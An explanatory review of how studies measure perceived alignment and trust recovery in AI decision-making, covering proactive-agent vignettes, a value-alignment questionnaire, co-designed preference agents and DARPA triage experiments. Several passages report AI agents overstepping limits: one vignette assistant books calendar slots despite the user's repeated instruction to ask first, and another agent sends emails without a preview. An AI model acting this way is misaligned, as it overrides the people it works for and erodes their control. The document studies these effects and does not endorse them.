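# Measuring perceived alignment and trust recovery in AI decision-making: how study design shapes the results

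## What happens in a study of perceived alignment and trust recovery?

In an experiment on perceived alignment and trust recovery, participants see an AI system make a decision for them, such as which appointment to book or how to answer an email. They rate how well the decision fits what they care about and how much they trust the system. In many of these experiments, the AI does something unwelcome partway through, and the researchers keep collecting ratings to see whether trust comes back.

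The subject grew out of older research on automation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers in the 1980s found that people often followed computerised advice even when it was clearly wrong, and that some operators ignored control systems they should have heeded. An assistant built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can go beyond advice by reading its user's calendar and acting on what it finds, sometimes before the user asks for anything. It can therefore complete a task correctly but in a way the user did not want.

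### A simulated week with an assistant

Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built an experiment around that case. Most of their paper is about Proactivity-Gym, a software testbed in which AI agents help simulated users over several simulated days, but they also ran a study with 30 people: 8 undergraduates, 16 graduate students and 6 working professionals. Of these, 26 had already used AI agents. Each participant received 10,000 Korean won for completing a questionnaire that took about 40 to 60 minutes.

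The questionnaire contained 14 scenarios. In ten, participants mainly chose between two versions of an assistant's behaviour. The other four were logs of an assistant's work over a week, covering study sessions, grocery shopping, deliveries and a workshop. Participants read each log in instalments ending on Days 2, 4 and 7. After each instalment, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the assistant and how appropriate it had been for the assistant to ask first or go ahead.

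In the study-session log, the user takes a language class after work and keeps putting off review. The agent has access to the class app and the calendar, and it can book a 15-minute review slot with a reminder ten minutes beforehand. On Day 1, the user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding anything. On Day 2, the app posts a unit on ordering in a café. The agent proposes a slot from 20:00 to 20:15 the next evening and books it after the user agrees. The user repeats the instruction on Day 3. On Day 4, the app posts a unit on asking for directions, and the agent books 19:30 to 19:45 and sets the reminder before telling the user. The evening was free and the user can delete the entry at any time, so the agent's only fault is that it did not ask first.

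Oh and colleagues kept the agent's work correct in all four logs but varied what they call intervention depth, meaning how far the agent proceeds on its own. It can prepare material quietly, suggest a step, or carry the step out. A step counts as aligned if its depth matches what the user asked for, and as misaligned otherwise. One log was aligned throughout, and two were misaligned throughout. In one of the misaligned logs, the agent kept acting without the approval its user required. In the other, it kept asking for approval its user had waived. The remaining log mixed aligned and misaligned steps.

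| Agent's behaviour at two successive checkpoints | Average change in trust (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Aligned, then aligned | +0.17 |
| Misaligned, then misaligned | −0.44 |
| Aligned, then misaligned | −1.86 |
| Misaligned, then aligned | +1.27 |

Average trust stayed high in the consistently aligned log and fell in both misaligned logs. Trust changed most when the agent's behaviour changed, and it fell more than it recovered. In the sequence aligned, misaligned, aligned, average trust was 4.43 on Day 2 and 3.43 on Day 7. Yet participants rated the appropriateness of the agent's last action at 4.71. They saw that the agent was behaving properly again but trusted it less than before. One wrote that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

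These figures come from fewer people than the study's 30 participants. Only the mixed log contains a change of behaviour, and it came in several versions. The averages show this, because whole-number ratings from 30 people can produce 4.70 or 4.73 but not 4.71. If every rater answered every question, the three averages for the aligned-misaligned-aligned sequence fit a group of 7, 14, 21 or 28, and 7 looks most likely if the researchers divided the participants among the versions. In a group of seven, two very disappointed people could account for the whole one-point shortfall.

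The survey page may have shifted ratings in the same direction. It displayed each participant's earlier score ("Your earlier trust rating on Day 2 was 4/5") beside the new question. Seeing that score next to a broken instruction is a fairly strong hint that the rating should change.

Participants were also rating on behalf of an imaginary user, whose wishes might differ from their own. To check for this, Oh and colleagues asked participants beforehand how they would want such tasks handled. When two agents did equally good work, participants picked the one that respected the user's instruction in 85.7% of cases where the instruction matched their own preference, and in 90.6% of cases where it did not. So they took the user's side and judged whether the agent obeyed someone else's instruction. That is not quite the same as judging whether it shared their own values.

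### The AI judges were more forgiving

In the testbed, two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, act as judges in place of humans. They read the record of each run and score how much the simulated user would trust the agent. Their trust scores correlated much more strongly with the quality of the agent's work (0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none) than with whether the agent kept to the user's preferred depth (0.23). Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, chose the preferred depth on only 52.4% of tasks, but the judges still gave it 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence.

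Oh and colleagues conclude that AI judges tolerate misaligned intervention more than people do. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is unknown because the people and the models never rated the same logs. Much of the misalignment in the testbed was also milder. When the user had delegated a task outright, agents finished without a valid attempt at it in 77.21% of cases.

People also forgive that sort of timidity. Another set of comparisons put an agent that completed the work at the wrong depth against one that respected the right depth but left the work incomplete. Participants chose the second agent in 68.3% of cases when the user had required approval, but in only 15.0% when the user had handed the task over. Human raters might therefore have shown some of the same leniency as the judges.

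### What trust means, and where the idea comes from

Many definitions of trust in this field go back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people at work. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", based on the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust therefore differs from predictability, because a boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable but doesn't make them more willing to bring it. Trust also differs from taking a risk, since a person can be willing to take one and never do so.

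In 2004, Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which includes following the AI's output, checking it, delegating to the AI or ignoring it. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on. Because trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, a trust rating is weak evidence of what the rater would do.

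Lee and See also discussed calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, an idea earlier automation researchers had worked with since the late 1980s. More trust is not always better. An agent that ignored an explicit, repeated instruction at one of three checkpoints deserves less trust than one with a clean record, so the people whose trust stopped at 3.43 may have judged it rather well.

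Here trust means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an AI's decisions, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust. They argue that when participants have nothing at stake, the right word is confidence. By that standard, the language-class log measures trust only loosely, because a stray calendar entry does little harm and a user who approves every booking in advance is barely vulnerable. A high score on Day 2 may therefore reflect satisfaction with an obedient assistant as much as willingness to depend on it.

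### Alignment, violation, repair and recovery

Perceived alignment is how closely a person thinks an AI's values, goals and preferences match their own after seeing it act. This definition follows *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a 13-item questionnaire to measure perceived alignment. In the paper's example, an AI assistant handles a lecturer's email. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses, citing the lecturer's own rules and past refusals. The lecturer would have agreed to the extension, because in a case this serious they put care for the student above the rule.

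The example shows that a study can vary decision alignment and reason alignment separately. Decision alignment means that the AI chooses the option the person would favour, and reason alignment means that it justifies the choice by values the person holds. The assistant cited consistency, which the lecturer values, but reached a decision the lecturer would have rejected. Trust differs from both kinds of alignment because, as Hegemann and colleagues point out, people can trust an agent that pursues outcomes they would not endorse. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the closest measure to perceived alignment is the appropriateness rating, a single question about one narrow preference.

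A trust violation is an event that researchers put into a study to lower trust, such as an error or an unwanted choice. The unapproved booking on Day 4 is an example. Trust repair is something done afterwards to restore trust, such as an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise. Trust recovery is the rise in trust after a violation, whatever its cause. Oh and colleagues studied recovery through the agent's conduct alone, varying whether it went back to respecting the user's instruction. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) includes a deliberate repair. A robot fails at a construction task, then apologises and displays a sad face. Participants rate their trust before meeting the robot, after a success, after the failure and after the apology.

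Trust might rise after an apology even if the apology had no effect, so studies usually include a second group that gets no repair. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot breaks the trust of 38 people, then explains itself to only 19 of them. Researchers call this a between-subjects design because each participant sees only one condition. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, as Oh's participants saw both consistently aligned and consistently misaligned agents. This design needs fewer people and cancels out the difference between generous and harsh raters, but participants judge each agent against the previous one and may guess what the study is about.

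### Reading about an agent and using one

A scenario is a described situation in which the AI makes a decision and the participant judges it. A trial is one round of seeing a decision and responding to it, so the language-class scenario has three trials. A session is one continuous sitting. A vignette is a scenario that people read or watch without using a working system. All 14 scenarios in the study by Oh and colleagues are vignettes.

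In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates each spent about 45 minutes giving tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, for the task in which the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Participants regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. This complaint is much the same as the one in the language-class log. It comes from people who had watched the software act, and it makes the finding of Oh and colleagues easier to believe. Because each rating belongs to a different task, the low score for the email does not show whether trust had fallen from an earlier level or later recovered.

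### The choices that shape a result

The two experiments differ on nearly everything a researcher has to decide.

| Choice | Oh and colleagues | Pochampally and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Written accounts of an assistant's behaviour | A working agent |
| What goes wrong | The agent ignores a stated wish about asking first | The agent acts without showing a preview |
| When people rate trust | Days 2, 4 and 7 of a simulated week | After each task |
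| How many scenarios | 14, of which 4 track trust over time | 5 |
| Who takes part | 30 students and professionals | 20 computer science undergraduates |
| What the result is compared with | The same person's ratings at other checkpoints and of other agents | The same person's ratings of other tasks |

Whether a study can detect recovery depends on when participants rate their trust. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 22 measured trust after the interaction and only 13 measured it after every trial. A single rating at the end cannot show whether trust fell and recovered or never changed.

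The kind of failure matters because a broken instruction gives people reason to doubt that the agent will respect their wishes, while a botched delivery gives them reason to doubt that it can do the job. If a study uses only one scenario, such as calendar bookings, its result may depend more on that scenario than on how people respond to AI agents in general. The median study in the survey had 48 participants, and most of the studies recruited people with no experience of either the system or the task. Oh's participants, however, all used language models at least four days a week, and people who know these systems well may react differently to a mistake than newcomers do.

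The baseline for judging recovery is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Trust in the agent that went from aligned to misaligned and back to aligned ended one point below where it started. Over the same simulated week, trust in agents that stayed aligned rose by 0.17 points a step, so the shortfall would probably be somewhat larger if measured against an agent that had never been misaligned.

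## How is perceived alignment measured?

Researchers measure perceived alignment mainly by asking people about it. Many write their own rating questions, such as Oh and colleagues' single question about appropriateness. Since October 2026 they have also had a validated scale, a questionnaire whose items researchers have tested on large samples. Researchers can also ask the participant and the AI the same questions and count how often their answers match. This measures alignment independently of the participant's perception, and the two can differ.

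### Home-made rating questions

Researchers can write their own questions quickly and fit them to the task. Hegemann and colleagues cite three creative tools, ToMigo, PromptCharm and DuetUI, whose developers asked users how well the results matched their intentions. Because each team words its questions differently, scores from different studies are hard to compare.

A single question can also mix several judgements. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a chatbot for about a month. An AI then answered five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, as if it were the participant. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated from 1 to 6 how much each was "like me". Some rated an answer highly for its opinion and others for its tone, so a high score could reflect either one.

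The AI based one answer on the participant's chats, one on their responses to a values survey, one on random values, and one on the opposite of their values. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the chat-based answers scored 77% and the survey-based ones 73%. The random ones scored 51%, partly because they were bland and agreeable enough for most people to accept, so 77% is less impressive than it would look on its own.

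### Building the Perceived Value Alignment Scale

To build the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, Hegemann and colleagues collected questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork and shared understanding between people and AI. They took 1,429 items from 79 papers and reworded them to suit any system, mostly with the help of a language model. They then removed 1,045 items as repetitive or irrelevant and another 110 that assumed a particular use or type of interaction, which left 274 items.

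Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or scale development rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4. The 106 items with an average rating above 2.5 stayed in. Only four of the seven researchers considered themselves experts in AI alignment.

Next, people in the US and UK each viewed one of six scenarios and rated their agreement with all 106 items. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a photo editor and a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's will. Hegemann and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of items, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. An item's loading is a measure of how strongly it is tied to a factor.

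One common statistical rule suggested eight factors and another suggested six. The researchers chose two, because further factors explained much less of the variation in people's answers. They kept only items that were strongly tied to one factor and almost unrelated to the other. This removed 88 of the 103 items still in the analysis, 56 of them because they were tied to both factors. The researchers dropped two more based on a second sample, leaving 13.

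Eight of these items measure value understanding, meaning whether the AI seems to grasp what matters to the person and why. The other five measure value manifestation, meaning whether the AI's actions and their results fit what the person wanted.

The paper's sample sizes are slightly inconsistent. For the first survey, the abstract gives 607 people, while the text says that 601 completed it and that 518 remained after 88 careless responses were removed. But 518 and 88 add up to 606. For the second survey, the text gives 296 people. Removing 41 should leave 255, but the abstract gives 259. Removing 75 for a separate analysis should leave 221, but the paper gives 225. Both reported figures would be correct if the survey had started with 300 people. These discrepancies are too small to matter much, but the two factors are based on answers from 518 people rather than the 607 given in the abstract.

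### Scoring one participant

People answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The manifestation items are all complaints, so researchers reverse them by subtracting each answer from 6. A higher score then always means better perceived alignment. The formulas are:

- Value understanding = the sum of the eight answers ÷ 8
- Value manifestation = the sum of the five reversed answers ÷ 5
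- Overall score = (value understanding + value manifestation) ÷ 2

Suppose the lecturer whose assistant refused a student's extension fills in the scale. These answers are invented, and the items are paraphrased.

| Item | Factor | Answer | Score | In short form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers a different outcome from mine | Manifestation | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Its reading of my input disappointed me | Manifestation | 4 | 2 | No |
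| I reject the action it prefers | Manifestation | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| It led me away from what I wanted | Manifestation | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| The outcome didn't match my aim | Manifestation | 4 | 2 | No |
| It understands how its actions affect me | Understanding | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| It is aware of the meaning in our interaction | Understanding | 4 | 4 | No |
| It understands things as a human would | Understanding | 3 | 3 | No |
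| It can put itself in my shoes | Understanding | 3 | 3 | No |
| It understands the world around us | Understanding | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| We have similar identities | Understanding | 3 | 3 | No |
| It knows why I prefer a certain action | Understanding | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| It realised that our approaches differed | Understanding | 2 | 2 | No |

The manifestation score is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.60, and the understanding score is 26 ÷ 8 = 3.25. The overall score is the average of the two, 2.43. A plain average of all 13 items would be 2.62, because the eight understanding items would outweigh the five manifestation items. The lecturer thinks the assistant knows them fairly well but did the wrong thing. There are no figures for what people typically score, so 2.43 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score for another system, condition or point in time.

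The short form uses six items, three from each factor. An algorithm picked them to reproduce the full scores as closely as possible. On this form, the lecturer would score 1.33 for manifestation and 3.67 for understanding, or 2.50 overall. Across participants, overall scores on the two forms correlated at 0.96. This correlation is partly automatic because the six items count towards both scores. Hegemann and colleagues also tested the short form on the same data they had used to create it.

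Both forms are reliable in the sense that people answer the items within a factor consistently. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and they generally want at least 0.70. The full scale reached 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding, and the short form reached 0.84 and 0.79.

### A careful car and the wrong London

A scale of alignment should give lower scores to a misaligned system. To test this, Hegemann and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car turning left across traffic. The car either waited for oncoming vehicles to stop or made a risky turn. Other participants read a chat in which a user asked a travel agent to plan a budget trip to London. The agent either planned a trip to England or picked London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

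In the final comparison, 658 people each saw one version. The table gives the gap between the good and bad versions in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Manifestation | Understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful car and risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Right London and wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The scale clearly distinguishes good behaviour from bad, but it is less clear that the difference it detects is one of values. An agent that sends someone to the wrong continent has made a factual mistake, and almost anyone would rate it poorly, whatever their values. The risky turn could reflect a preference for speed over safety, but it could also be bad driving. The lecturer's email would be a harder test, because the assistant does a competent job that only someone with different priorities would accept. The scale still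 needs to be tested with a matched comparison of that kind.

### Does the scale measure something other than trust?

In the second survey, 225 people also completed an established questionnaire on trust in automation. Total trust correlated at 0.64 with manifestation and 0.60 with understanding, which means it shares about 41% of its variation with manifestation and 35% with understanding. The strongest correlation was between manifestation and the part of the trust questionnaire about reliability and competence, at 0.67, or about 0.76 by a method that allows for measurement error. Both figures are below 0.85, the point at which researchers often consider two scales too similar to count as separate.

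The overall score is harder to tell apart from trust. On the short form, the two correlated at 0.73, so they share just over half their variation. A study that reports only the overall score therefore has weaker evidence that it measured something besides trust. Neither factor correlated strongly with how much people like technology in general (0.17 and 0.11), so the scores don't simply reflect that liking.

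Better evidence would be a case where alignment falls but trust doesn't, or the reverse. The car and London comparisons can't provide much of it, because the 495 people Hegemann and colleagues recruited specifically for these comparisons completed only the alignment scale.

### Two factors, or two kinds of wording?

All five manifestation items are negative statements about the AI, and all eight understanding items are positive or neutral. The two factors may therefore partly reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording.

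This has happened with other questionnaires. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, gave 1,266 students one of four versions of an 18-item questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. The original version, with nine positive and nine reversed items, appeared to measure two things. When the items were all positive or all reversed, a single factor fitted the answers reasonably well.

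Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that its items split into two groups, trust and distrust. They see good reasons to treat the two as separate attitudes. A year earlier, however, Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, had warned that wording alone could produce such a split, because some people skim and miss that an item is reversed, while others have no strong opinion and mildly agree with both a statement and its opposite.

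Careless answers affect reversed items most. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, found that 11% of 1,112 Turkish students failed an attention check. All six reversed items in the 36-item questionnaire were among the ten that careless answers distorted most. Hegemann and colleagues removed people who seemed careless, which should help, but this doesn't exclude attentive people who tend to agree with whatever they read.

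One manifestation item in the 15-item version was worded positively: "I can influence [this system/agent]'s decision-making process and outcomes." The researchers dropped it because its loading in the second sample was only 0.27. A low loading would be expected if the other items grouped together because of their negative wording. But this item is also about control, while the others are about unwanted actions and results, so the difference in subject may explain the low loading instead.

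The car videos suggest that the factors differ in more than wording. The risky turn lowered manifestation scores over three times as much as understanding scores. If both factors measured the same opinion, their scores should have fallen by similar amounts, unless items worded as complaints are more sensitive to bad events. Both content and wording probably contribute to the difference.

Wording matters most when researchers interpret the two scores separately. Someone who answers 4 to every item gets 4 for understanding, 2 for manifestation and 3 overall. The overall score is correctly neutral, but the separate scores seem to describe an AI that understands the person but acts against their wishes. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that this pattern could point to a system that lacks the ability or permission to act on what it understands, but it could also come from a person who agrees with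 every item. To measure how often this happens, researchers could write positive and negative versions of every item and assign them at random, much as Zhang and colleagues did.

### One scenario, rated once

Each participant in the scale's validation judged a single vignette on one occasion. The manifestation items refer to "what I wanted" and "what I had aimed for", but the researchers had written the request for a trip to London, so participants had to imagine wanting the trip.

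Hegemann and colleagues didn't ask anyone to complete the scale twice, reasoning that perceived alignment should change as people interact with a system. That is reasonable, but it means we don't know how much scores drift when nothing has happened. A study of recovery would need that information, because a rise of, say, 0.3 after an apology could be ordinary drift.

The manifestation factor might also recover faster than the understanding factor, because most manifestation items concern the latest action or outcome, while most understanding items concern what the AI is like in general. Similarly, participants in Oh and colleagues' study approved of the agent's last action but still trusted it less than before.

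### Comparing the AI's answers with the person's own

Another way to assess alignment is to check the AI's answers against the participant's. Yun and colleagues had their 20 participants complete a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. An AI then filled in the same questionnaire for each participant, using only that person's chats. (Other experiments use value profiles to build advisers that agree or disagree with a participant by design.)

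The AI had clearly learned something about the participants, but not much. On a six-point scale, its answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% and 44.4% for two sets of random answers spread evenly over the scale.

Participants judged the AI more favourably. They compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's, and five of the 20 preferred the AI's. Eighteen agreed that a graph of topics the AI had drawn from their chats was accurate.

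Yun and colleagues treat perceived and actual alignment separately because the two can differ. One participant had rated the security of his country as important, at 5 out of 6. The AI gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the AI's explanation, he decided it was right and that he didn't think about the subject much. Comparing the two ratings gives a three-point error, but the participant thought the AI had understood him.

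### Agents that people helped to build

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) focuses on the gap between perceived and independently assessed alignment. Twelve people in the UK each helped create an AI agent to represent their preferences about home energy use. They first completed a survey about their values, personality and household, and a language model used their answers to write a description of each person.

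In an online interview of up to an hour, participants corrected the description and tested the agent. They answered questions such as whether poorer households should get cheaper energy, then read the agent's answers to the same questions. If the answers differed significantly, Fell used the participants' comments to revise the description and repeated the test if time allowed.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about five new scenarios, and the agents answered them separately. In the same survey, before seeing any of the agents' new answers, participants said how strongly they agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. Ten strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

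The new answers didn't justify that confidence. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while others almost never did. Unlike people, agents never chose the neutral option, and they were more likely to express strong support or opposition. One question was about a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid.

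Agents did best on questions where most people agreed, such as whether households should be able to pay to avoid blackouts. On those questions, an agent could match its person's answer without knowing anything about that person.

Participants had little chance to notice any of this. They had judged their agents on answers they had helped to correct, and the new survey covered subjects that the interviews had not. Some had also shifted towards their agent's views. One participant wanted cheaper tariffs for poorer households to vary by time of day, because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent made nearly the opposite point, stressing how hard it can be for such households to change when they use power. The participant still said that it had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

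Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. People tend to accept vague descriptions as personal, to value things they helped to make, and to like a flattering account of their own views. The study can't separate these causes because it had no comparison group. A simple check would be to show some participants an agent built for somebody else, much as Yun and colleagues' study included answers based on random values. Participants also only rated their approval of the agents, which doesn't show whether they would hand decisions over to them.

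### When people disagree with themselves

Fell argues that the gap between perceived alignment and the new survey's results doesn't show that real alignment was lower, because participants' answers to the survey weren't a fixed truth. One participant had opposed cheaper tariffs for poorer households in the interview, so Fell updated the agent to say so. In the later survey, the agent opposed a similar scheme and the participant was neutral, so the agent counted as misaligned even though it had repeated the participant's earlier view.

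People change their answers even on serious questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that a preference someone expresses once may not be the one they express next time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in each of three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice was difficult. An AI that always gave a person's usual answer would therefore match only 80% to 94% of their answers.

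One remedy is to measure how consistently people repeat their own answers and use that as the ceiling. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a large survey for building AI models of individual people, participants who answered the same questions again matched their earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for such models, about 88% of the people's own accuracy. Fell asked the new questions only once, so the 12 agents have no such ceiling.

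A ceiling helps if people's answers vary at random, but not if they have changed their minds, because then someone has to decide whether the AI should match the old view or the new one. Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. In Fell's study, a real change of mind is quite plausible because the interviews made people think about unfamiliar questions and showed them the agent's arguments.

Unstable answers can't easily explain all of Fell's findings. When people and their agents disagreed about car charging, the agent was always in favour and the person against. If people were wavering, some disagreements should have gone the other way. Wavering also wouldn't make the agents resemble one another. When Fell asked what discount people would want on electricity from a local school, their answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. *Digital Twins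 as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test of decision-making styles, where AI models of people had about the same average scores as the people but varied less. With 12 participants, Fell's evidence is only suggestive, but no participant could have seen the pattern from their own agent alone.

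## Do people trust an AI more when it decides as they would?

People tend to trust an AI more when it makes the choices they would make, but the effect on their ratings has been small in experiments so far. Much of the evidence comes from In the Moment, a programme announced in 2022 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme tests whether people would hand over life-and-death decisions to an algorithm that shares their priorities.

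### Triage decisions with no agreed answer

The programme began with triage, deciding which injured people to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes difficult decisions as those with no right answer, where experienced people disagree and must weigh conflicting values quickly. Researchers usually grade an algorithm by counting its correct answers, which they can't do for these decisions.

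DARPA borrowed a method from medical imaging to get around this problem. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies, so researchers collect many hand-drawn outlines and check whether the algorithm's outline falls within their range. Similarly, DARPA's In the Moment program puts trusted people through triage scenarios, measures the priorities behind their choices, and compares the algorithm's choices with theirs.

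The programme calls these priorities "attributes". *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, lists four. Merit focus is how strongly someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, and affiliation focus is how strongly they favour patients from their own military unit. The other two concern how much medics protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have.

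*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of merit focus. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are injured, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model with no special instructions treats the thief first because of the worse injuries. When researchers set it to weigh merit heavily, it treats the other person first.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one of the programme's contractors built such a system. A language model scores how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A formula then picks the option closest to the target, which can be a particular person's score:

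chosen option = the option with the smallest |option's score − person's score|

Suppose, using invented numbers, that treating the thief scores 0.1 for merit focus and treating the person who tried to stop the thief scores 0.9. A medic who scores 0.8 is 0.7 away from the first option and 0.1 away from the second, so the algorithm treats the person who tried to stop the thief. For a medic who scores 0.2, the distances are reversed, so it treats the thief.

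An alignment score measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match a particular person's. DARPA wanted a score that would predict trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition is demanding because someone who delegates a decision gives up the chance to make it.

DARPA planned to measure this willingness by showing triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm that did not use the human attributes, and a human professional. The triage professionals would say which decision-maker they would delegate to, without knowing which was which. Hiding this information stops people's general feelings about AI from affecting their answers, but the answers may not hold once people know they are dealing with software.

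British trials in October 2025 took the same approach. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes how medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities were either close to their own or far from them. The medics learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The account gives no results.

### What the military medics chose

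In an American study, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants first made their own triage decisions, and the researchers used these to work out each person's attribute scores. Participants then saw decisions by an AI aligned with them, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI, and rated their trust in each.

People trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched them on a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The rest came from other factors, including differences in how generously people rate.

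The medics' choices look much more decisive. When they had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the programme's second-phase target, which Kitware gives as an increase from 60% to 85%.

The two results are compatible, because someone who always slightly prefers the aligned AI will always pick it, even if their trust ratings for the two barely differ. But the medics had to delegate to one of the two AIs, so the 85% measures only which one they preferred. They might have chosen neither if they had been allowed to.

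McVay and colleagues also had people perform triage in virtual reality, and participants' attribute scores predicted whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. The scores therefore seem to capture something about how people behave, at least in a simulation, as well as how they answer written questions.

### A pilot with 263 civilians

Another team in the programme tested whether explanations add to the effect of alignment. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 218 people through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online tasks. None had medical or triage training, because the researchers wanted to see how trust forms without expertise.

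Participants made a choice in each of four written triage scenarios. They then read a similar scenario in which a hypothetical decision-maker had made the choice, and rated their trust in the decision-maker on a five-point scale. In one pair, both scenarios included a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the child's sex, the injury and its cause differed so that participants wouldn't immediately notice the repetition. The decision-maker's alignment score was 1 if it made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one.

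One group could click a button to read an explanation of each choice, a second saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none. The published p-values are consistent with each person giving eight ratings, probably one for each of the two possible choices in the four dilemmas. That would make about 2,100 ratings, all about the same four dilemmas.

Smith and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something changes. Here the event is a trust rating above a given point on the scale, and the method assumes the ratio is the same at every point.

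| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the participant, rather than the opposite | 1.87 | 1.08 to 3.25 | .02 |
| No explanation, rather than one behind a button | 0.64 | 0.38 to 1.08 | .10 |
| Explanation on display, rather than behind a button | 0.94 | 0.54 to 1.63 | .82 |

The ranges are based on the paper's standard errors. The first row applies to the group with the button, and the other two apply to decisions that went against the participant's own.

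If half of the decisions that went against the participant were rated "agree" or better, an odds ratio of 1.87 would raise that share to about 65%. A starting share of 20% would rise to about 32%. The paper overstates this effect when it describes people as 1.87 times as likely to give a higher rating, because odds grow faster than probabilities.

By the same arithmetic, taking the explanation away would lower a 50% share to 39%. But a p-value of .10 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if explanations had no effect, and researchers usually require at most one in twenty. The result doesn't establish that people trust an AI less when it gives no explanation, although Smith and colleagues count it as support for that hypothesis. It also doesn't show that explanations are useless, since the range runs from a large fall in trust to a slight rise.

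The paper's abstract also states that explanations helped most when the participant and the AI had already made the same choice, but the data don't support a claim in either direction. Showing an explanation rather than none multiplied the odds by about 1.5 when the two disagreed and by about 1.1 when they agreed, which is the opposite of the stated pattern, but the tests for such a difference were far from significant (p = .89 and .36).

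The result for alignment is stronger, but part of it may come from the questions. Participants rated statements about how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how well it matched their own approach to decisions. If the trust score includes the statements about matching, it should rise with alignment almost automatically.

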